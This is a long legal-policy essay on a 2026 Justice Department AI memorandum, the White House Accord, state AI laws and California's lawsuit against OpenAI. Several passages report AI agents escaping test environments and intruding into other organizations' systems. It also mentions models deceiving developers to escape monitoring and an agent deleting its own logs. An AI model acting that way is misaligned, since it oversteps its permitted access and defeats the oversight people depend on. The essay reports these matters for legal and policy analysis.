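Privacy law gives companies a reason to delete records. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation generally lets a company keep personal data only as long as it needs the data for a stated purpose. Corporate Compliance Insights published an objection to the department's earlier guidance on messaging apps on privacy grounds, arguing that no law requires such broad retention and that companies therefore have no legal defense for it. Blanche says he is creating no new legal obligations, so companies still can't tell a European regulator that his memorandum required them to keep the data.

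The objection is strongest against keeping every customer's chat indefinitely. European law also recognizes a company's legitimate interests, including defending itself against legal claims, so a company could probably justify keeping logs of an agent's payments and contracts for a fixed period. Robinson's points to watch include how prosecutors treat retention choices made to comply with privacy laws.

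Logs can also expose conversations that people thought were confidential. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in Manhattan, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that attorney-client privilege did not cover documents a fraud defendant had created with Claude and later given to his lawyers. Claude is not a lawyer, the defendant had not used it at a lawyer's direction, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to share users' data with the authorities. A manager who asks a chatbot whether last night's order was legal may therefore be creating evidence that prosecutors can use. A business contract with zero data retention might strengthen a claim to confidentiality, but the claim to privilege could still fail because the chatbot is not a lawyer.

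A large archive is also attractive to thieves. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret access keys. An agent's logs may contain passwords, which a company should remove before storing the logs.

Logs are cheap to store but expensive to review. If the furniture maker's agent produced a gigabyte of logs a day, five years of logs would cost roughly $40 a month to store at typical 2025 cloud prices. *Where the Money Goes* (2012), a RAND study of large companies' lawsuits by Pace and Zakaras, found that review accounted for about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents. AI has since made review cheaper, but lawyers still have to check what it finds.

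Prosecutors may also struggle with the volume of records. In Bloomberg Government's *Ex-DOJ Official Says Trump Team Ditched Digital Litigation Focus* (2025), John Haried, who had just left his job as the department's electronic litigation director, said the new leadership had disbanded the structures for helping government lawyers process growing amounts of digital data and had not replaced them. If he is right, a short timeline with the supporting logs attached may help a company more than handing over a million log entries.

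### When deleting records becomes a crime

American law doesn't require companies to keep every record, and most companies delete old ones on a schedule. In civil cases, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be months before anyone files one. From then on, the company must take reasonable steps to save relevant records, including switching off automatic deletion.

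When Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google over its app store, Google let many employee chats disappear after 24 hours despite its duty to preserve evidence. The judge told jurors they could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and in December 2023 the jury found against the company. A judge could give a similar instruction about an AI agent's logs if a company failed to preserve them.

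Section 1519 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly destroy, alter, conceal or falsify a record with the intent to obstruct a federal investigation. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. The investigation need not have begun, because the section also covers acts done "in relation to or contemplation of" a federal matter. Congress passed the statute in 2002, after Arthur Andersen shredded documents about Enron.

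Prosecutors must still prove intent. When the Supreme Court overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction under a different obstruction law, it noted that managers ordinarily do nothing wrong by telling employees to follow a valid document retention policy.

Suppose the furniture maker's system automatically deletes its logs after 180 days, and the army's auditor writes on day 150. If the staff who receive the letter don't think of the logs and the system deletes them a month later, the company may face penalties in a civil case, but nobody has committed obstruction. A manager who reads the letter and shortens the deletion period to seven days to get rid of the logs has almost certainly committed obstruction. It is less clear whether a manager who knows about the deadline and says nothing has "destroyed" the logs, but a sensible lawyer would advise against taking that risk.

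An agent could also delete the logs itself, perhaps while freeing up storage. As with other offenses, prosecutors would need to find a person who intended the result. A company that expects an investigation should therefore take away its agents' ability to delete records and tell its vendors to save any records they hold.

Zero data retention makes speed more important. Another of the memorandum's sample questions is whether a company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. Prosecutors can require a provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request, but this doesn't help if the provider never stored the prompts. Even if the company starts saving prompts that afternoon, it can't recover those from the night of the contract.

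### How voluntary the records are

As a legal matter, Blanche is right that the guidance requires no particular record-keeping procedure. Prosecutors can't charge the furniture maker just for not saving its agent's prompts. But other laws already require some records. A federal contractor must generally keep the records supporting its costs for three years after final payment, so the company would have to keep the timber order anyway.

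Keeping more records can help a company avoid prosecution. Under the March 2026 enforcement policy, the department will decline to prosecute companies that report misconduct, cooperate and repair the damage, unless limited aggravating circumstances apply, according to Manatt's *DOJ’s First‑Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy*. The policy expects companies to say who was responsible. If the furniture maker doesn't know what its manager told the agent, it can't do that, and it will have trouble showing that it has fixed the cause.

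A company with nothing to hide will usually do better if it keeps records, because a prompt might be the only proof that a manager gave a lawful instruction. A cynical company might still prefer to keep few, since a missing prompt could leave a jury with a reasonable doubt about what the manager intended. But most corporate cases end in negotiation, where the company has to persuade prosecutors rather than a jury.

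Small companies have less choice about which records they keep. A firm with twenty employees that buys a ready-made agent can usually keep only the logs its vendor lets it export. If the vendor offers none, the firm has its best chance of meeting Blanche's test before it signs the contract, when it can still ask for logs or buy a different agent.

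## The voluntary White House Accord as a yardstick

Blanche does not tell companies which controls to adopt, but he refers prosecutors to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short document that describes some. President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed it on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign.

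The Accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Its commitments are titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### Four layers of control

The commitments apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones. The companies gave no dates in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on a timetable with the White House's Super Intelligence Force on December 3, the day Blanche issued his memorandum.

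| Layer | What each company should do | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by December 31 |
| Outside auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Hire the auditor by December 31 |
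| Board oversight | Have a committee of independent directors receive reports from everyone above and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to hold a meeting by January 31 |

Suppose a laboratory tests a model on computers that should have no internet connection. Engineers set up the barrier, the internal team tries to get through it, and the auditor examines whether the team tried hard enough. If the team finds a hole and the engineers delay closing it because a product launch is near, someone other than the engineers should tell the directors about the delay.

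The companies agreed to monitor risks including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. By then, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments, and Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organizations' systems without authorization. Mascellino's account of the risks does not include ordinary corporate crimes such as false billing or price fixing.

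The Accord has no enforcer and no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Stan notes that the December timetable includes a date for the companies to hire auditors but none for the auditors to finish their work. The companies and the White House have not fully defined the "key areas" the controls must monitor, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

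The minimum standards were still two months away when Blanche recommended the Accord to prosecutors, so a prosecutor who read it that week could learn who should check whom but not how thorough the checks should be.

### What the memorandum does with it

Blanche calls the Accord informative, according to Robinson. Smalley reports that Blanche cites it when saying that companies should have rigorous internal controls to make sure their technology works as planned, and should quickly detect and fix problems.

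"Informative" is weaker than the "great weight" that prosecutors must give to the department's list of factors in corporate fraud cases. Prosecutors can use the Accord as a source of questions, such as whether anyone outside the engineering team tests an AI agent's limits. A company without such testing can describe what it does instead. A company refused a declination only because it had no outside AI auditor could reasonably complain to the prosecutor's superiors.

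### How a promise can gain legal weight

Prosecutors cannot charge a company with breaking the Accord, because it is not a law, but the Accord could still matter in a case brought on other grounds. For example, a signatory's model might break into a bank's network during a test in March 2027, and the bank might then learn that the signatory never hired an auditor.

The bank could sue for negligence and use the Accord to show what the company knew. The company would struggle to call the break-in unforeseeable, since one of its leaders had signed a document describing that danger. The bank would also argue that the company itself considered an outside audit a sensible precaution.

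Courts treat the second argument with caution. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer who had slipped on a puddle in a store pointed to the company's own rules on cleaning up spills. The trial judge told jurors they could treat those rules as showing how much care Wal-Mart thought was ordinary. The Indiana Supreme Court reversed the verdict, reasoning that a company may choose to be more careful than the law requires and that courts should not discourage that extra care. The rules could still be evidence, and a court could take the same approach to the Accord.

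The Accord would be less useful in California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion, because the intrusion took place two months before OpenAI signed. California's rules of evidence generally bar using a precaution taken after an accident to prove earlier negligence. A judge would have to decide whether signing the Accord counts as such a precaution.

In a criminal case, the signature would show that the company knew of a general risk, which falls well short of showing that it intended a particular break-in. The memorandum gives this use of the Accord limited support, since a signed list of risks is relevant to how well a company's leaders understand those risks. Using the signature to prove a mental state would be a lawyer's inference, and would be hard to defend given Blanche's principle that even deficient controls do not necessarily prove one.

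A signatory could also get into legal trouble for falsely claiming to have kept its promises. Failing to keep a promise is not fraud if the company meant to keep it when it signed. But if the company told investors in January that it had an outside auditor when it had none, that would be a false statement of fact. The December timetable makes such lies easier to prove, because anyone with access to the contracts can check whether a company hired an auditor by a certain date.

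Vague assurances are much safer for companies than specific ones. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by shareholders of the health insurer Cigna who had relied on its general statements about integrity and compliance. The mining company Vale paid $55.9 million to settle a case over a more specific assurance. After one of its dams in Brazil collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people, the Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits while telling investors that all its dams were certified as stable.

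The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers, including by falsely claiming to follow a voluntary code. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million after the commission accused it of misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking and of falsely claiming to follow an advertising industry group's code of conduct. The commission could seek a fine because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case. Normally, a company's first deception of this kind leads only to an order to stop.

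Andrew Ferguson, the commission's chairman, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and attended the meeting that set the Accord's deadlines. He might therefore have to decide whether to pursue companies over promises he helped arrange. These cases would be based on securities and consumer protection law, so they would not depend on Blanche's memorandum.

The Accord could also affect companies that never signed it. Hackers broke into the computers of the hotel company Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the payment details of more than 619,000 customers. When the Federal Trade Commission sued, Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of what security the law required. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2015, partly because the commission had published a guidebook in 2007 that advised against many of the practices at issue. The guidebook was not binding,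 and Wyndham had never promised to follow it.

A prosecutor could similarly argue that Amazon or a supermarket chain knew from the Accord what good oversight looked like. The memorandum comes closest to supporting this argument, because Blanche did not limit his reference to the Accord to the six signatories. But he did not tell prosecutors to hold other companies to the Accord, so applying it to them is an inference.

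Some advisers were already applying the Accord more widely. A month before the memorandum, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues at EY, 2026) presented it to corporate boards as a reason for more active oversight of AI. EY sells audit and consulting services and would benefit if more companies wanted AI audits.

### Hospitals and retailers

Much of the Accord makes little sense for a hospital that buys AI tools. The hospital cannot monitor a model during training, and it has no reason to check whether its billing software could help someone make a chemical weapon. It needs to know whether the software bills for treatment patients never received or shows patient records to the wrong people.

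The division of work is easier to copy. A billing manager could run daily checks on the software, and a compliance officer from outside the billing department could compare a sample of bills with patients' charts. Many hospitals already hire outside firms to review their billing, and those firms could add the AI's bills to their samples. A committee of the hospital's board could receive the results. For details, a prosecutor would do better to consult the compliance guidance that the health department's inspector general published in 2023. That guidance is also voluntary, but it was written for health care.

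Even dividing the work may be too much for a small retailer. If a chain of twelve shoe shops pays $15,000 a year for a chatbot that grants refunds, an outside audit could easily cost more than the chatbot. The owner could instead cap refunds at $100 and have a bookkeeper check twenty of them each week.

Other areas of law already make such allowances. The federal Sentencing Guidelines accept less formal compliance programs from small organizations, where, for example, managers can monitor staff by walking around. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller public companies from having an outside auditor examine their financial controls. Prosecutors who apply the Accord to a shoe shop without similar allowances would hold its refund chatbot to a stricter standard than Congress sets for some public companies' accounts.

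A retailer that bought its AI from a signatory could also reasonably cite that as evidence that it chose its supplier carefully. But an audit of how OpenAI controls its models would not show whether the retailer let its chatbot approve refunds of $5,000.

### Responsibility or self-policing

Supporters see the Accord as a quick way for AI companies to accept responsibility without waiting for legislation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian think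 tank the Cato Institute, calls the framework in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation but argues that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The argument about speed is a good one. If the companies meet their deadlines, they will have hired auditors about three months after signing. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, and many of its duties started later. The signatories also acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn their commitments into laws or regulations, so the Accord could serve as a trial of rules that Congress might adopt.

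Critics see the Accord as unenforceable. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which cites *Newsweek*. *Newsweek*'s commentary objected that morality is a poor way to regulate such a dangerous technology, particularly in corporate boardrooms.

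The record on earlier pledges gives the critics some support. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary AI commitments to the Biden White House, including every signatory of the new Accord except xAI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed.

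The chemical industry's experience was worse. It started a program called Responsible Care after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of the program improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. Unlike the program at that time, the Accord requires outside audits, which may make it harder for companies to sign and then do little.

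The value of the audits will depend on the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the Accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors. Schellman sells AI assurance services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work, which gave the firm a strong reason to keep its client happy. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies. The Accord has no such board, and the six companies will hire their own auditors.

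## What refusing to be a general regulator means

In the memorandum, Blanche wrote that the Justice Department will not act as a "general regulator" of AI development or deployment. He also promised that federal law enforcement will "investigate and prosecute" misconduct involving AI, as Smalley reports.

Blanche had made the same distinction in September 2026. Reuters' *Attorney General Blanche says DOJ would probe AI-related violations* (2026) quotes him telling reporters at the White House that "there's a lot of criminal laws" covering AI. He added that he did not think it was the department's role to regulate AI. By the end of the month he had also rejected new AI laws, saying "We don't need it" (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*).

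The word "general" matters because the department already regulates a few things. Its Drug Enforcement Administration decides which doctors and pharmacies may handle opioids. Since April 2025 the department has also enforced its own rule against sending large amounts of Americans' sensitive data to China and five other countries. That rule already bars an AI company from selling the genetic data of 10,000 Americans to a Chinese partner.

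### Before and after the harm

In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until the American company applying to sell it supplied better evidence that it was safe. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects, harming about 10,000 babies, most of them in Europe, before sellers withdrew it. The company had given doctors sample pills while it waited for approval. The agency later asked the Justice Department to prosecute, but the department declined in 1964.

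Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, needed only doubts about thalidomide's safety to keep it off the US market. Prosecutors needed evidence of a crime, and by the time they looked for it, babies had already been born with birth defects.

Federal regulators review some uses of AI. The Food and Drug Administration has authorized more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, and bank examiners can ask how a lender's software makes decisions. But developers don't need federal approval to release a general-purpose model. A hospital's software for reading scans may have gone through federal review, while the chatbot that drafts its letters to patients probably has not.

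Waiting for harm before stepping in makes sense when most uses are harmless. If every shop needed federal approval for its refund chatbot, thousands of honest owners would pay for a process meant to catch a few cheats. The case for waiting weakens as the possible harm grows, because no fine could make up for the harm if a model helped someone spread a disease.

### The legal status of the guidance

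An agency that wants to make a binding rule usually has to publish a draft, invite comments and explain its final decision, and companies can challenge the rule in court. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which sets these requirements, exempts general statements of policy. Blanche could therefore issue his memorandum without consulting anyone, but he could not use it to impose duties on companies. In February 2025 Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, reinstated a ban on department guidance that tries to bind people outside the government. The ban probably helps explain the disclaimer on the memorandum's cover page.

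The guidance gives companies no rights either. In a December 2025 speech, Blanche offered the "usual caveat" that the department's enforcement policies are internal guidance for prosecutors, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Deputy Attorney General’s Keynote Address at ACI Conference* (2025).

The Supreme Court has backed the government on this point. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), an IRS agent had secretly recorded a taxpayer offering him a bribe, without the approval that the IRS manual required. The Court let prosecutors use the recordings. It reasoned partly that agencies might stop writing such rules if courts excluded evidence every time an agency broke one.

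Suppose a prosecutor refused to look at a trucking company's excellent records of its AI agents. The company's lawyers could complain to the prosecutor's supervisors, who might well overrule the decision, but they could not ask a judge to throw out the charges on the ground that the prosecutor had ignored the memorandum.

Blanche or a successor can also withdraw the guidance at any time. In 2013 the department told prosecutors to give low priority to marijuana businesses that followed state law. Investors put money into the industry, but in January 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions canceled the policy in a one-page memo. No wave of prosecutions followed, but the businesses had no legal way to hold the department to its earlier position.

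AI companies are exposed in the same way because prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges. A company that commits an offense in December 2026 could face charges as late as December 2031, nearly three years into the next presidential term.

### Regulation by prosecution

In her 1982 book on the Securities and Exchange Commission, *Regulation by Prosecution*, former commissioner Roberta Karmel objected to officials making policy by bringing cases when they could have written rules that everyone could read beforehand. Critics later made the same complaint about the Justice Department's settlements with companies.

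In April 2025, as deputy attorney general, Blanche issued a memo on cryptocurrency titled "Ending Regulation by Prosecution", in which he wrote that the Justice Department "is not a digital assets regulator". A month later, the department's Criminal Division cited that memo and told prosecutors to avoid overreach that "punishes risk-taking". The AI memorandum continues this policy.

The cryptocurrency memo also shows how little protection such a promise gives a defendant. Blanche told prosecutors to stop holding services that hide the source of cryptocurrency responsible for their users' actions. The department still went ahead that summer with the trial of Roman Storm, a founder of one such service, Tornado Cash. A jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

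Critics of regulation by prosecution point out that few companies risk going to trial. When a company accepts prosecutors' terms, its lawyers tell their other clients about them, and those clients adopt the terms as a precaution. A demand made of one company can then spread through an industry even though no legislator or judge has considered it.

Some of those demands have been odd. In 2005 the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, accused of misleading investors, signed a deferred prosecution agreement with federal prosecutors in New Jersey. Among other things, it agreed to pay for a professorship in business ethics at Seton Hall University's law school, where the US attorney, Chris Christie, had studied. The department restricted such payments in 2008. Jennifer Arlen, in *Prosecuting Beyond the Rule of Law* (2016), argues that these agreements let individual prosecutors create new duties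 for companies with very little outside control.

Blanche's questions could spread in a similar way. A law firm might add the question about reconstructing an AI agent's actions to a checklist, and an insurer might copy the checklist into its application form. A company that keeps no logs could then pay more for cover, even though no law requires them. The day after the memorandum came out, Compliance Week ran a headline saying the guidance "sets the bar". One headline is weak evidence of how companies will behave, but Compliance Week's readers include the compliance officers who decide what to copy.

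The fear behind this behavior may be exaggerated. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), Gabriel Markoff examined publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. But prosecutors may have offered gentler deals to the companies most likely to collapse, so those in his sample may have been the ones that could survive a conviction.

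In its defense, the department says prosecutors would ask these questions anyway. Before December 3, a prosecutor in Houston could have requested an agent's logs and drawn conclusions if there were none, and the company might not have expected it. Publishing the questions gives companies time to prepare without changing what is illegal, which is what Woodward meant by predictability.

If a supermarket chain keeps no record of what its ordering agent does, the missing records matter to a prosecutor only if someone commits a crime. If a manager uses the agent to defraud a federal food program, for example, the missing records make a declination less likely. Under ordinary regulation, by contrast, a workplace safety inspector can fine a factory for a missing guardrail before anyone has fallen.

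Blanche is right that he has not written a regulation, but a large company can't treat the questions as optional, because one of its employees will probably break the law eventually. A family business faces much less pressure.

### What Washington asks of AI developers

Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, developers can volunteer their models for federal testing before release. The Commerce Department had already done such testing by agreement. In 2024, its AI safety institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its public release. They could report problems to Anthropic but could not stop the release.

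Voluntary tests can find faults, and developers have reasons to cooperate, since government experts know things about weapons that a private laboratory does not. The system is weakest with a company that is short of money and behind its competitors, because that company gains the most from skipping the tests. The order allows it to skip them, and if it never signed the White House Accord, it can skip the Accord's outside audits too.

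Congress could make testing compulsory. On September 24, 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged it to establish a comprehensive framework for AI development immediately, according to Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). Senators have disagreed about the direction such a law should take, as three bills introduced in September 2025 show:

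| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Make developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day for releasing one without complying |
| AI LEAD Act | Dick Durbin (Democrat) and Josh Hawley | Let injured people, states and the US attorney general sue developers over defective AI systems |
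| SANDBOX Act | Ted Cruz (Republican) | Let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules |

None of the three bills has become law, and any that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

The Durbin bill would change Blanche's position the most. It would let the attorney general sue over a defective AI system without having to find an employee with a guilty mind, so the department could act on many accidents that are outside criminal law.

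### State laws

California and New York have done more than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation by a large developer.

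New York's RAISE Act is similar and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who will have 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

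These are regulations in the ordinary sense. A developer that publishes no plan breaks California's law even if its models never hurt anyone. But neither state requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so no one in either state has Kelsey's power to refuse it.

The Hugging Face intrusion exposed gaps in SB 53. The law's definition of a critical incident includes loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An intrusion that took data and injured nobody might not meet either description.

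### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the intrusion. The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. Bonta had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30.

The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other, from 1872, lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights a whole community shares. Classic examples are a blocked road and a factory that poisons a river.

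Bonta says OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while it trains and experiments with them, and that it knew these models could behave destructively. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped from the test environment and were misusing other organizations' resources. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. Bonta treats that admission as proof of poor monitoring and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

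Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. The company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If he can prove those numbers, this may be the easiest part of his case, because a judge can compare OpenAI's public statements with its internal records without deciding how an AI laboratory should run its tests.

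OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Hugging Face found that the intruders accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications.

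Pointing out that competitors have the same problem is a weak defense against a charge of deception, because it does not make OpenAI's own statements true. It is a better defense against the nuisance claim. If every leading laboratory sometimes loses control of its agents, a judge may hesitate to call only one of them a public nuisance.

Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, ruling that the law did not cover the marketing of a legal product. California's courts have been more receptive to nuisance claims. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint decades earlier, and they later settled for $305 million. The California Attorney General's Office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), presents the OpenAI case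 in similar terms, saying the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments.

The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a small sum for OpenAI. But California judges can also count each misleading message as a violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he challenges.

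A court order on how OpenAI runs its tests could matter more than the penalties. A judge might require a stronger barrier between test agents and the internet, or a person on duty whenever agents practice hacking. OpenAI would then have to follow detailed safety rules that no legislature had written, and its competitors would probably study them. Critics of regulation by prosecution could make the same complaint about Bonta that they make about federal prosecutors. The main difference is that, unless the parties settled, a judge would have to approve the rules after hearing both sides.

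At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI when Bonta filed his case, according to Boone. They allege that ChatGPT has harmed children and given adults dangerous advice. So the department's decision not to regulate AI has left OpenAI facing lawsuits from at least nine states, any of which could win a court order the others did not ask for.

### Federal challenges to state laws

The Trump administration sees this variety as the problem. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. The order's premise, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, is that a "patchwork" of state rules holds back innovation more than a light national standard would. In the memo creating the group, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026),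 Bondi quoted Trump's warning about "50 different regulatory regimes". Under the order, some states could also lose federal broadband money.

The administration has a point about the cost of compliance, since a start-up with ten employees can't easily track fifty definitions of a high-risk system. The argument is less convincing against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because their main duties fall on a handful of very large developers.

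In April 2026 the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado over a state law that required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it exempted efforts to increase diversity. In May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one, which gave the department much of what it wanted but left its legal argument largely untested.

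Other state laws may be harder to overturn. A federal statute can override a conflicting state law, but Congress has passed no general AI statute, and an executive order can't take the place of one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.

The department can also argue that a state is unconstitutionally burdening trade between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the law changed how farmers in Iowa kept their animals. If California can regulate pork this way, it can probably require a company based in San Francisco to publish a safety plan.

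Free speech may be a better argument. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined terms such as hate speech. A developer might argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to speak about risks. California would answer that a description of safety tests is factual information about a product, much like a list of ingredients.

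States have also resisted other federal routes. In December 2025 Bonta joined 23 attorneys general in opposing an attempt to override state AI laws through the Federal Communications Commission (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). Some attorneys general who want Congress to act may still object to a federal law that stops states from going further.

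Suing states is consistent with Blanche's refusal in the narrow sense that the department would not be writing rules, but it would still be helping to decide which rules AI companies must follow. If it got SB 53 struck down, it would also remove a source of information its prosecutors want, because that law requires developers to write down how they manage serious risks and to report some failures promptly. Prosecutors would then have to rely more on what companies chose to record and admit.

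### Nvidia and the question of favor

A system that relies on prosecutors to act after the event depends on them treating companies alike. Weissmann argues that they do not, citing Nvidia. He says Blanche had no basis for praising the company, because the department had never completed an investigation of it.

Weissmann knows this area of law well, having helped prosecute Arthur Andersen. He also worked on the special counsel's investigation of Trump's 2016 campaign and has criticized Trump for years. His post does not identify a crime by Nvidia.

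Nvidia has close, publicly documented ties to the Trump administration. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the White House Accord, and the company donated to Trump's new White House ballroom. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the proceeds, which gives the government a financial interest in the company's exports. However, federal prosecutors have charged several people with smuggling servers containing Nvidia's chips. News organizations also reported in 2024 that the Justice Department was investigating Nvidia under antitrust law, but it is not clear what became of that inquiry.

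None of this proves that Nvidia received special treatment, but the worry is reasonable because outsiders would have almost no way of finding out. Prosecutors don't have to explain why they left a company alone. A company that faces charges can claim selective prosecution, but under a 1996 Supreme Court ruling, it must offer some evidence that the government spared others in a similar position before it can demand the department's files.

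Flexible guidance adds to the difficulty. Radical Compliance's *The New FCPA Era Arrives* suggests that Blanche's 2025 policy on the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the main US law against bribing foreign officials, may have been ambiguous on purpose, because ambiguity leaves officials freer to choose their targets. The same could be true of a memorandum that tells prosecutors to ask whether controls were "reasonable". But detailed rules would not remove the problem, since officials can also choose whom to hold to them.

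Roger Alford, a senior antitrust official whom the Justice Department fired in July 2025, accused its leaders of letting well-connected lobbyists influence the settlement of a merger case involving Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The department rejected the accusation.

Political favor gives a company only limited protection. State attorneys general can sue a company that the federal government favors, as Bonta's case shows, and so can customers and shareholders. A new administration could also bring charges within the five-year period, unless the president had issued a pardon first.

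### The politics of leaving AI alone

The administration's position has become harder to defend politically. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety even if those rules slowed development. Smalley notes that some Republican lawmakers now also object to the hands-off approach.

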